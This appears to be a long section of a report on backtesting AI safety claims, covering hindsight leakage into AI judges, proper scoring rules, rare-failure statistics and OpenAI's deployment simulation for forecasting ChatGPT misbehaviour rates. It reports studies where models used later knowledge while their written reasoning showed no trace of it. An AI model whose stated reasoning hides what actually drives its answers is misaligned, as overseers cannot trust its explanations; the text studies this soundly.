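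Search results that contain only genuinely old pages can still hint at later events, because today's search engine determines which pages appear. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the Covid pandemic.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 questions. They scored its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The model averaged 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, it averaged 0.11. This is close to a worst case, since the researchers chose questions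 for which the search had returned at least one page with the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, reports a smaller effect. An AI judge flagged search results that revealed later facts, and removing suspect forecasts did not materially change the system's scores.

### AI judges that already know what happened

Leakage is a small risk when an AI model only labels incidents, as in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues. The risk is greater when a model judges what a 2024 claim meant, or how likely a failure looked at the time, because its training data may describe the failure.

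Telling the judge to ignore the outcome does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found lower error on questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends, than on questions about later events. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of explanations did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

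Warning an AI judge may work no better. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether information about earlier scores shifts an AI judge's verdict. In the case where the researchers tried to correct this, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect, so it is safer to withhold the information.

A date alone can make a model draw on what it knows about later events. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models US economic data labelled with the wrong date. When the label pointed to a crisis, such as autumn 2008, the models tended to predict falling markets. All six of the 2026 models in the study did this. Similarly, a judge that sees "OpenAI, July 2026" above a claim might recall the Hugging Face breach.

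Another option is to use a judge model whose training ended before the failure, but published cutoff dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, although it could have guessed this from earlier press reports. Jia found that stated cutoffs were mostly wrong in the other direction, being too late rather than too early. Some models' recall of market outcomes faded up to eight months before the stated date. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as the safe limit, provided that nobody has since added newer information to its system prompt. The judge must also have no access to web search.

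Leakage into judges can be small. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues at an investment firm, 2026) compared ratings of the same texts about healthcare companies by GPT-2, a 2019 model, and by current models. If the current models had used knowledge of later share prices, their ratings should have predicted returns better than GPT-2's, and this advantage should have shrunk for texts from after their training. For returns over one and three months, the advantage was negligible and did not shrink. The twelve-month result was inconclusive.

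An instruction to ignore later knowledge may work less well for famous AI failures than for the share prices of drug companies. In the study by Li and colleagues, the instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, a difference they attribute to heavier news coverage of the latter.

### Tests built from the failures they "predict"

Suppose a model deceives its users in a new way, and the developer then writes a test that detects this behaviour. If a backtest counts that test among the developer's pre-release evaluations, the evaluations will appear to have predicted the failure, because one of them was written after the failure to detect it.

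Choosing among old tests can be just as misleading. A useless test that labels each of six past models "safe" or "unsafe" at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. A backtester who tries 100 such tests has a 79% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Backtesters can avoid this by fixing the set of tests first and scoring it only on failures that came to light afterwards.

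Knowing the outcome can bias even careful work. El Lahib and colleagues refined their AI judge's instructions while checking them against the same 134 hand-labelled pages they used to measure its accuracy. The judge's 76% agreement with the human labels may therefore somewhat overstate its accuracy.

### Why before-and-after scores cannot settle the matter

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a much higher score on the earlier questions does not establish that the model remembered the answers, though that is the usual conclusion. The model also has legitimate knowledge of conditions shortly before its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less useful as time passes, an effect the paper calls recency.

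Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for how well human forecasters had done. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that same period, the gap between the halves became small and statistically insignificant for every model.

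They also prove that no number of extra questions can solve the problem. The error an auditor observes before the cutoff is the model's honest error minus the amount by which leaked knowledge reduced it. Suppose the average squared error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after. The honest error may have been 0.20 throughout, with leakage reducing it by 0.05 before the cutoff. Fresher knowledge may instead have lowered the honest error to 0.15 before the cutoff, with no leakage at all. The earlier questions may also have been harder, with an honest error of 0.30 that leakage reduced by 0.15. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

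This weakens the 52% figure from Li and colleagues, which is based on a before-and-after gap. They also made a better comparison, in which two models answered the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on data from that period, had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. But DeepSeek also had more recent background knowledge, so remembered answers may not explain the whole difference.

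### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for how much leaked knowledge improves a squared-error score. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the fraction of the distance from *h* to *y* that leaked knowledge moves the forecast. The new forecast *p* is

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

p − y = (1 − w)(h − y).

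The squared error is therefore (1 − w)² times what it was, and the share that leakage removes is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose an honest forecaster gave a 10% chance that a safeguard would fail within a year, and it failed. The forecast's squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

| Leaked share *w* | Forecast | Squared error | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.81 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.397 | 51% |
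| 0.5 | 55% | 0.2025 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If knowledge of the outcome half leaks into the forecast, the forecast moves only to 55%. That still looks like honest uncertainty, but the error falls by three quarters.

If the safeguard had held, the honest error would have been 0.01, so leakage could hardly have reduced it. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising failures, which are the ones a safety backtest most needs to score fairly. If ten claims each have an honest 10% chance of failure and one fails, the average error is 0.09. If a judge half-remembers that failure and knows nothing about the other nine claims, the average falls to 0.029, and the forecasts look about three times as good as they were.

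Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. The leaked outcomes lowered the first copy's error, especially when it had read more documents about a question. With 64 documents per question, the reduction in error ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

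The formula fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the benefit on the hardest ones, where the model used less of what it had read. On those, *w* was about 0.16 at the highest dose, compared with about 0.5 on easier questions. At 0.16, the forecast in the safeguard example would rise to about 24% and the error would fall by 29%, so a reduction of three quarters is probably too high for a very surprising failure. The formula also assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, but a false rumour of a jailbreak would point away from it.

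### Which lessons carry over to safety claims

The algebra applies to any yes-or-no forecast scored by squared error, including a forecast that a safeguard will fail. Later information can also enter a safety backtest in the same ways, because the backtest relies on the same search engines, the same AI judges and people with the same hindsight. The percentages don't carry over, so a search for old system cards won't necessarily leak answers 41% of the time.

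Safety backtests have one advantage over backtests of AI forecasters. A developer's claim is recorded in a dated document, so later knowledge cannot improve it, whereas an AI forecaster makes its prediction today. Knowledge of the outcome leaks in when somebody interprets the claim or assigns a number to it. For example, a backtester who knows that a failure occurred might translate "very unlikely" as 15%, while one who doesn't know might choose 3%.

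Knowledge of the outcome is also a bigger problem for safety backtests than for forecasting research. Forecasting researchers can average over hundreds of questions, but a safety backtest may contain only a few serious failures, most of them well known to anyone qualified to judge them.

### Remedies and their costs

Preregistration is the easiest remedy. Before looking for failures, the backtester publicly records the list of claims, how each will be interpreted, the follow-up window, the search procedure and the scoring rule. Jia also published a digital fingerprint of the study plan, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The main drawback is less flexibility, because the backtester must disclose every later change. Zhang and Stadie disclosed such a change when they noticed an imbalance in one of their tests and added a version with a narrower range of questions. Even with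 preregistration, someone who writes a plan in 2026 already knows the famous failures of 2025 and could unintentionally write rules that catch them.

**Outcome blinding** addresses this by having people who have not seen the outcomes interpret the claims and assign probabilities, while others search for the failures. It takes more people and works badly for well-known cases, since few experts could interpret a claim about Claude Fable 5 without knowing that Anthropic suspended it. Removing names and dates helps, but can remove details that define the claim's scope. A practical compromise is to ask raters which cases they recognised, then report the results with and without those cases.

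Archived sources can replace live search. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies of web pages with reliable dates, though they did not test how well these work. Pages that nobody saved at the time will be missing. To avoid search rankings shaped by hindsight, Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword search or older search models, and accept that these may find much less.

Keeping live search but deleting any page that mentions later events introduces its own bias. If a page originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, deleting the page removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

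A more selective method is to check each statement in an AI model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a system that looks up when each statement became public, discards those from after the cut-off, and makes the final forecast from the rest. Compared with date-filtered search alone, it cut the measured share of leaked reasoning by 83–89%, while accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) instead trains models to use only evidence from before each question's date, which reduced the share of leaked statements from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This takes hours of training for each model and task, and requires a level of access to commercial models that outsiders rarely have. Both methods check only what a model writes down, so they could miss the influence of later knowledge that Li and colleagues found even when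 explanations showed no leaks.

**A clean control model** is one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. The auditor compares how its error and the newer model's error change over time, and attributes the difference to leakage. The control can be less accurate overall, but without leakage, both models' accuracy must change over time in the same way. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 when they used GPT-5 as a carefully matched control, but the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 when they deliberately substituted the outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a safety backtest, the older model could do the judging itself, though it would read complicated documents less well.

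**A jump test** compares questions that resolved just before and just after the judge's training cutoff. The judge's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.052 in the copy they trained on outcomes and 0.012 in the other copy. Four commercial models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. But a second comparison, between GPT-5.5 and forecasts that related models made before the outcomes were known, showed a jump of 0.078.

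The jump test needs an accurate cutoff date and many questions on both sides of it. Even with 1,646 questions, the test of the four commercial models could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. A safety backtest is unlikely to include dozens of resolved claims from the few months around one model's cutoff. The test is therefore more useful for vetting an AI judge on general questions beforehand than for correcting its scores on safety claims.

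Where there is time, Zhang and Stadie prefer to avoid the problem altogether by forecasting events that have not happened yet.

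## How to score claims when failures are rare

Suppose a developer publishes twenty safety claims, each giving a different safeguard a 5% chance of failing within a year. A year later, four of the safeguards have failed. At 5% each, the developer should have expected about one failure, so it looks overconfident. Evaluators can use a scoring rule to quantify this and compare the developer with others who forecast the same events.

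### Two scores for a stated probability

The **Brier score** from the previous section is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of failure and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failed claim in the example scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and each of the other sixteen scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The mean is

(4 × 0.9025 + 16 × 0.0025) / 20 = 0.1825.

Someone who had given every safeguard a 20% chance of failing would have done better, with a Brier score of 0.16. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for rain forecasts. It added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as the ones used here.

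The **logarithmic score** is −ln p if the safeguard failed and −ln(1 − p) if it held. A stated 5% scores 3.00 when the safeguard fails and 0.05 when it holds, for a mean of 0.640. The flat 20% forecast has a lower mean, 0.500, so it does better on this score too.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a safeguard fails, the Brier score is 0.98 when the stated chance of failure was 1% and 0.9998 when it was 0.01%, which is almost the same. The logarithmic score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and it is infinite when the stated chance was 0%. The logarithmic score is therefore better for comparing claims like these, but a single mistake can dominate the result.

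The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. An evaluator might give 60% to three of the failed safeguards, 0.1% to the fourth, and 10% to each of the sixteen that held. This evaluator's Brier score is 0.082, about half that of the flat 20% forecast. The logarithmic score is 0.506, slightly worse than the flat forecast's, because of the 0.1% given to a safeguard that failed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data. A backtester therefore has to choose a score that suits its intended use, and should do so before seeing the outcomes.

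Errors in the recorded outcomes also matter more for the logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues show that forecasters can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities when such errors occur. Suppose a forecaster believes that a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of failing, but backtesters record 2% of outcomes wrongly. The chance of a recorded failure is then about 2.1%, and the forecaster can expect a better score from stating 2.1% than 0.1%. In one set of forecasting questions, an AI search tool determined the outcomes and got 1–5% of them wrong. Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak could easily produce a similar error rate.

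### Why an honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they do not believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores among the strictly proper rules.

Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the probability the forecaster states. The expected Brier score is

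q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. If someone believes the probability is 20% but states 5%, their expected score increases by (0.05 − 0.20)² = 0.0225. This equals the difference between 0.1825 and 0.16 in the example, where 20% of the safeguards failed.

The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero at p = q and positive when p is above q. The expected score is therefore again lowest when the forecaster honestly reports p = q.

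Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), and anyone who believed that failure was less likely than not would minimize it by stating 0%. On the twenty claims, the worst forecast, a flat 0%, would get the lowest penalty at 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the developer's 5% and 0.32 for a flat 20%.

### Scoring a predicted rate

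If a rate claim predicts a rate of p, and K of N sampled conversations contain the failure, the **binomial negative log-likelihood** is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

This is the logarithmic score summed over all N conversations, so it is proper for the same reason. It measures how surprising the observed count would be if the prediction were right. For the twenty claims it is 12.80, or 0.640 per claim. Williams and colleagues used the per-conversation version to test their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

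When failures are rare, predictions differ only slightly in log score per conversation, but the differences add up over a large sample. Suppose 30 failures turn up in 100,000 conversations. A predicted rate of 3 in 10,000 scores only 0.00013 higher per conversation (using natural logs) than a predicted rate of 1 in 10,000. Over the whole sample the difference is 13, so the observed count is about 425,000 times more probable under the better prediction.

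A tester who saw no failures in a sample might predict a rate of zero, and the first failure would then bring an infinite penalty. Williams and colleagues avoid this with **Jeffreys smoothing**, which replaces K/N with

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

If there are no failures in 100,000 conversations, the predicted rate is then about 0.5 per 100,000. Laplace smoothing, an older alternative, predicts a rate of (K + 1)/(N + 2) after K failures in N conversations, which here is about 1 per 100,000.

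For most descriptive results, Williams and colleagues use the **symmetric multiplicative error**, which is the larger of the predicted and true rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 6 per 100,000, predictions of 2 and 18 are both wrong by a factor of three. The measure is easy to understand and suits rare harms, where people care more about whether a forecast was ten times too low than about the difference in percentage points. However, it ignores how much data there is. One case against three gives the same error as 1,000 against 3,000, although chance could easily explain the smaller difference. When a count is zero, the error also depends on the smoothing method. If the prediction was 5 per 100,000 and nothing happened in 100,000 conversations, the error is a factor of ten with Jeffreys smoothing and five with Laplace. Williams and colleagues considered the measure poorly suited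 to statistical tests, so they used the likelihood for those.

### Calibration, and telling risky systems from safe ones

Calibration is easy to check when every claim has the same probability, as in the example, where the developer gave each safeguard a 5% chance of failing and 20% of them failed. When the probabilities vary, a backtester groups claims with similar probabilities and compares those probabilities with each group's failure rate. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

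A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Giving every safeguard a 20% chance of failure matches the failure rate in the example but doesn't help a regulator tell which safeguards are more likely to fail. Suppose an evaluator instead gives 30% to ten of the safeguards, three of which fail, and 10% to the other ten, one of which fails. These forecasts are also calibrated, and they partly separate the risky safeguards from the safe ones.

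The Brier score captures both qualities. An online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, credits the meteorologist Allan Murphy with splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its failure rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's failure rate and the overall rate, so it is higher when the forecaster separates claims that fail from claims that hold up. Uncertainty is the overall failure rate times the overall survival rate, and no forecaster can change it.

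| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for all twenty | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| 20% for all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30% for ten, 10% for ten | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The area under the ROC curve separately measures the ability to tell risky safeguards from safe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen safeguard that failed had a higher stated probability of failure than a randomly chosen one that held, counting ties as half. It is 50% for any forecast that gives every safeguard the same probability, and 66% for the evaluator. Dividing all the evaluator's probabilities by ten would make the claims badly overconfident but leave this score at 66%. A developer whose probabilities are all too low may therefore still know which safeguards need work first.

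Judging forecasters by calibration alone can rank a less informative forecaster above a more informative one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%, but still has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

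### Choosing a fair baseline

The flat 20% forecast is the best single number for these twenty claims, but it relies on hindsight because nobody could have known it a year earlier. Brier faced the same problem with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%. Forecasters do not know the coming frequency, so Brier expected them to use an estimate from past climate records.

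For safety claims, a fair baseline is the failure rate of comparable earlier claims, counting only failures known when the new claims were made. Suppose 3 of 30 earlier claims had failed within a year. A flat 10% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.17 and a logarithmic score of 0.545. It beats the developer's 5% forecast on both, though by a smaller margin than a baseline chosen with hindsight, so the criticism of the developer still holds. For a rate claim, the natural baseline is the rate measured for the previous model.

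A **skill score** expresses the improvement over a baseline as a fraction. For the Brier score it is

1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score),

so 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than the baseline. The developer's skill is 1 − 0.1825/0.17, or about −7%. Against the hindsight baseline it would be −14%, and against a coin-flipper who always said 50% it would be +27%. A published skill score therefore means little unless readers know the baseline.

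Skill scores are also unstable in small samples. If only one of the twenty safeguards had failed, the developer's skill against the 10% baseline would have been +5%, and with no failures it would have been +75%. Gneiting and Raftery also note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. With only twenty claims, it is safer to rank by raw scores and use skill scores only to describe the size of the difference.

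Averaging rare failures with common ones in a backtest causes another problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events but no insight into the common ones gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events but modest skill on the common ones gets about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. A backtest that mixed everyday jailbreaks with catastrophic misuse would similarly reward skill at predicting the jailbreaks, so it should report the two groups separately.

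### Bad luck and shared causes

If 5% were the right probability and the claims were independent, the number of failures would follow a binomial distribution. The chances of zero, one, two and three failures would be 35.8%, 37.7%, 18.9% and 6.0%. The chance of four or more would be only about 1.6%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for that many failures. Regulators use a similar count to check banks' risk models.

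The 1.6% applies to a developer chosen before anyone looked at the results. If a backtester examined ten equally honest developers and reported the worst, there would be a 15% chance of finding a record this bad.

The calculation also depends heavily on whether the claims fail independently. Safeguards often share a design, and one new jailbreak technique may defeat several of them in the same week. Suppose the twenty claims fall into five groups of four, and the safeguards in each group always fail together. Each claim still has a 5% chance of failing, but any failure now brings three others with it. The chance that at least one group fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, so the record that looked like strong evidence against the claims when we assumed independence is now fairly ordinary.

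In that case the twenty claims carry only as much information as five independent ones. A common approximation for less extreme cases is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of claims, m is the size of each group, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With r = 0.5, the twenty claims count as eight. In practice r is hard to estimate from a few failures. A backtester can at least list the distinct causes and count how many separate events lie behind the failures.

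Forecasters can also gain by gambling when claims share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will discover a technique that defeats all twenty safeguards, and otherwise none will fail. An honest forecaster gives each claim 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who gives every claim 0% gets a perfect score half the time and the worst possible score the other half. The gambler scores worse on average, but in a contest with many entrants, a gambler who guessed right will probably finish first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky guess cannot decide every result.

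### What happens when only the failures count

After a serious incident, people ask who saw it coming. If they score only the cases that went wrong, they favour whoever always predicts disaster. In the twenty-claim example, a pessimist who gives every safeguard a 99% chance of failing scores far better than the other forecasters on the four failures, but far worse on all twenty claims.

| Stated chance of failure | Brier score, all twenty claims | Brier score, four failures only |
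|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1825 | 0.9025 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.784 | 0.0001 |

When the public judges forecasts only after a catastrophe, a skilled forecaster must choose between giving honest probabilities and looking good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012. The scientists won their appeals, and their acquittal became final in 2015.

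A simulation with 10,000 random outcomes compared two forecasters. One knew everything that could be known in advance, and the other, an "extremist", always predicted a value 2.5 units higher than the first. Over all outcomes, the well-informed forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The effect was strongest where outcomes were hard to predict. When outcomes were mostly predictable, the well-informed forecaster did better even on the extreme cases.

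AI safety failures are often hard to predict, and incident databases contain only failures, so ranking evaluators by how many listed incidents they had warned about could favor those who warn too often. Scoring every claim, including those about failures that did not occur, avoids this bias. It is still fine to group claims by their stated probability, such as all those above 10%, because the forecaster chose that number before the outcome.

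Backtesters who care most about severe harms can use weighted scores that remain proper. If a forecast gives a probability for every possible size of loss, one such score combines the Brier scores for "the loss will exceed z" over all values of z, with more weight on large values. In the simulation, Lerch and colleagues found that such scores ranked the well-informed forecaster first again. But in further experiments, these scores were often no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at detecting which of two forecasts was right, so the extra complexity may not be worthwhile.

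### How little a clean record proves

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30 as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications at all.

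If none of the twenty safeguards had failed, the limit would have been about 14% by exact calculation (the rule of three gives 15%). A year without failures would therefore not have established the developer's 5% figure. That would take about 60 independent claims with no failures, and a limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials with none. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

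The rule can also give a pessimistic forecast. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts on a safeguard and all of them fail. If the true success rate is at the 95% upper limit of 3 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts will succeed. Real attempts are rarely independent, because people copy methods that have already failed, so 1,000 similar attempts are weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

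A best estimate, unlike a limit, requires a prior, which is an assumption about which failure rates were plausible beforehand. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give quite different answers. The one behind Laplace smoothing puts the chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%, and the one behind Jeffreys smoothing puts it at 29%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that when there have been no failures, people should use a prior based on what they already know.

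Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start from an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%. An AI developer could start from the previous model's failure rate in the same way. The estimate would then depend on how similar the two models are, and a model with new abilities may need a much wider starting range.

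Using the upper limit as an estimate can also understate a danger, even though the limit is meant to be cautious. The newborn daughter of one of these statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disease was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate. Overstating how often an AI monitor raises false alarms could likewise lead people to underestimate the danger when it raises its first alarm.

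*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose ten safeguards each pass 100 independent trials. Adding up their ten limits of 3% suggests that the chance of at least one failing could be as high as 30%, but the thousand clean trials taken together support a limit of about 3% on that chance.

### Should a missed danger cost more than a false alarm?

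For society, releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one. It is tempting to build this into the score by multiplying the penalty for failures, but that makes the score improper. If a backtester multiplies the Brier score by nine whenever a safeguard fails, the best answer for someone who believes q is

9q / (9q + 1 − q).

With this weighting, a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 5% gets the best expected score by stating 32%. This is a numerical example of Chan's worry that harsher penalties for underestimating danger would lead developers to exaggerate it. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which holds for any strictly proper score reweighted by outcome.

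Scoring the decision that a probability leads to allows unequal penalties while keeping honesty the best policy. Suppose a regulator delays any release with more than a 10% stated chance of failure. The penalty is 0.9 for releasing a system that fails and 0.1 for delaying one that would have been fine. Someone who believes the chance of failure is q expects a penalty of 0.9q for a release and 0.1(1 − q) for a delay. These are equal at q = 10%, so nobody gains by stating a probability on the opposite side of the threshold from q. In the example, the developer's 5% leads to twenty releases and four failures, an average penalty of 0.18. The flat 20% leads to twenty delays, sixteen of them unnecessary, and an average penalty of 0.08.

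Under this score, forecasts of 11% and 99% earn the same result, since both lead to a delay. Averaging the score over many thresholds solves that. Gneiting and Raftery describe proper scores for yes-or-no events as weighted averages of this kind. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. A 1% threshold is right for someone who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so a backtester who shares that concern can use the logarithmic score without adding an extra penalty.

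The weather specialists' guide says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. For AI releases, it seems better to report the probability as estimated and be willing to act even when it is low. An exaggerated forecast may lead to the right decision once, but it will mislead other people who rely on the number, such as insurers.

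### Claims that come without a number

Some claims, such as "the safeguard will hold," state no probability.(Reading this as a 0% chance of failure would give an infinite logarithmic penalty after one failure, which is unfair to a developer that never claimed certainty.) Picking 5% because it sounds reasonable would attribute the backtester's opinion to the developer.

Sometimes the exact probability assigned to a developer's assurances doesn't affect the verdict. If four of twenty claims fail and all of them get the same failure probability p, the mean Brier score is (p − 0.20)² + 0.16, so any p below 10% scores worse than the 10% baseline. The backtester can report that the developer did worse than the baseline if its assurances meant a failure probability below 10%, and let readers decide whether they meant that. When the verdict does depend on the probability assigned, the backtester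 should show the range over which it changes.

A backtester can also measure what a phrase has meant in practice, which avoids inventing a probability for it. If a developer called twenty different failures "very unlikely" and four occurred, the observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. The backtester can then use 20% as the meaning of "very unlikely" when scoring the developer's later claims, but not the original twenty, because the 20% was calculated from their outcomes.

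Test results can become predictions in a similar way. Williams and colleagues had scores from tests made up of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each type of misbehaviour, they fitted the formula

log(rate in real use) = a × log(failure rate on the test) + b

to three earlier models, then put in the new model's test result to get a predicted rate. The method uses only information from before the release. With two unknowns and three data points for each type, though, one unusual model could change the prediction a great deal.

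Yes-or-no warnings can also be scored as they are. Suppose an evaluator flags eight of the twenty safeguards as unsafe, including three of the four that fail. The hit rate is 75%, and five of the eight warnings (63%) are false alarms. Both figures are necessary because flagging all twenty would raise the hit rate to 100% but also raise the share of false alarms to 80%.

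## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against real ChatGPT use

In 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether they could predict how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave after release. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, and compared them with what the model did in about 700,000 real conversations. They also worked out what the same method would have forecast for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. The typical forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 1.5, but overall the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

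### How deployment simulation works

The method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model. Suppose a user gave GPT-5.2 a contract, asked for a summary, and then asked when the contract expires. The simulation keeps everything up to the second question, deletes GPT-5.2's answer to it, and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
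2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an AI grader, and have it count each kind. The share of replies that contain a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviours in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

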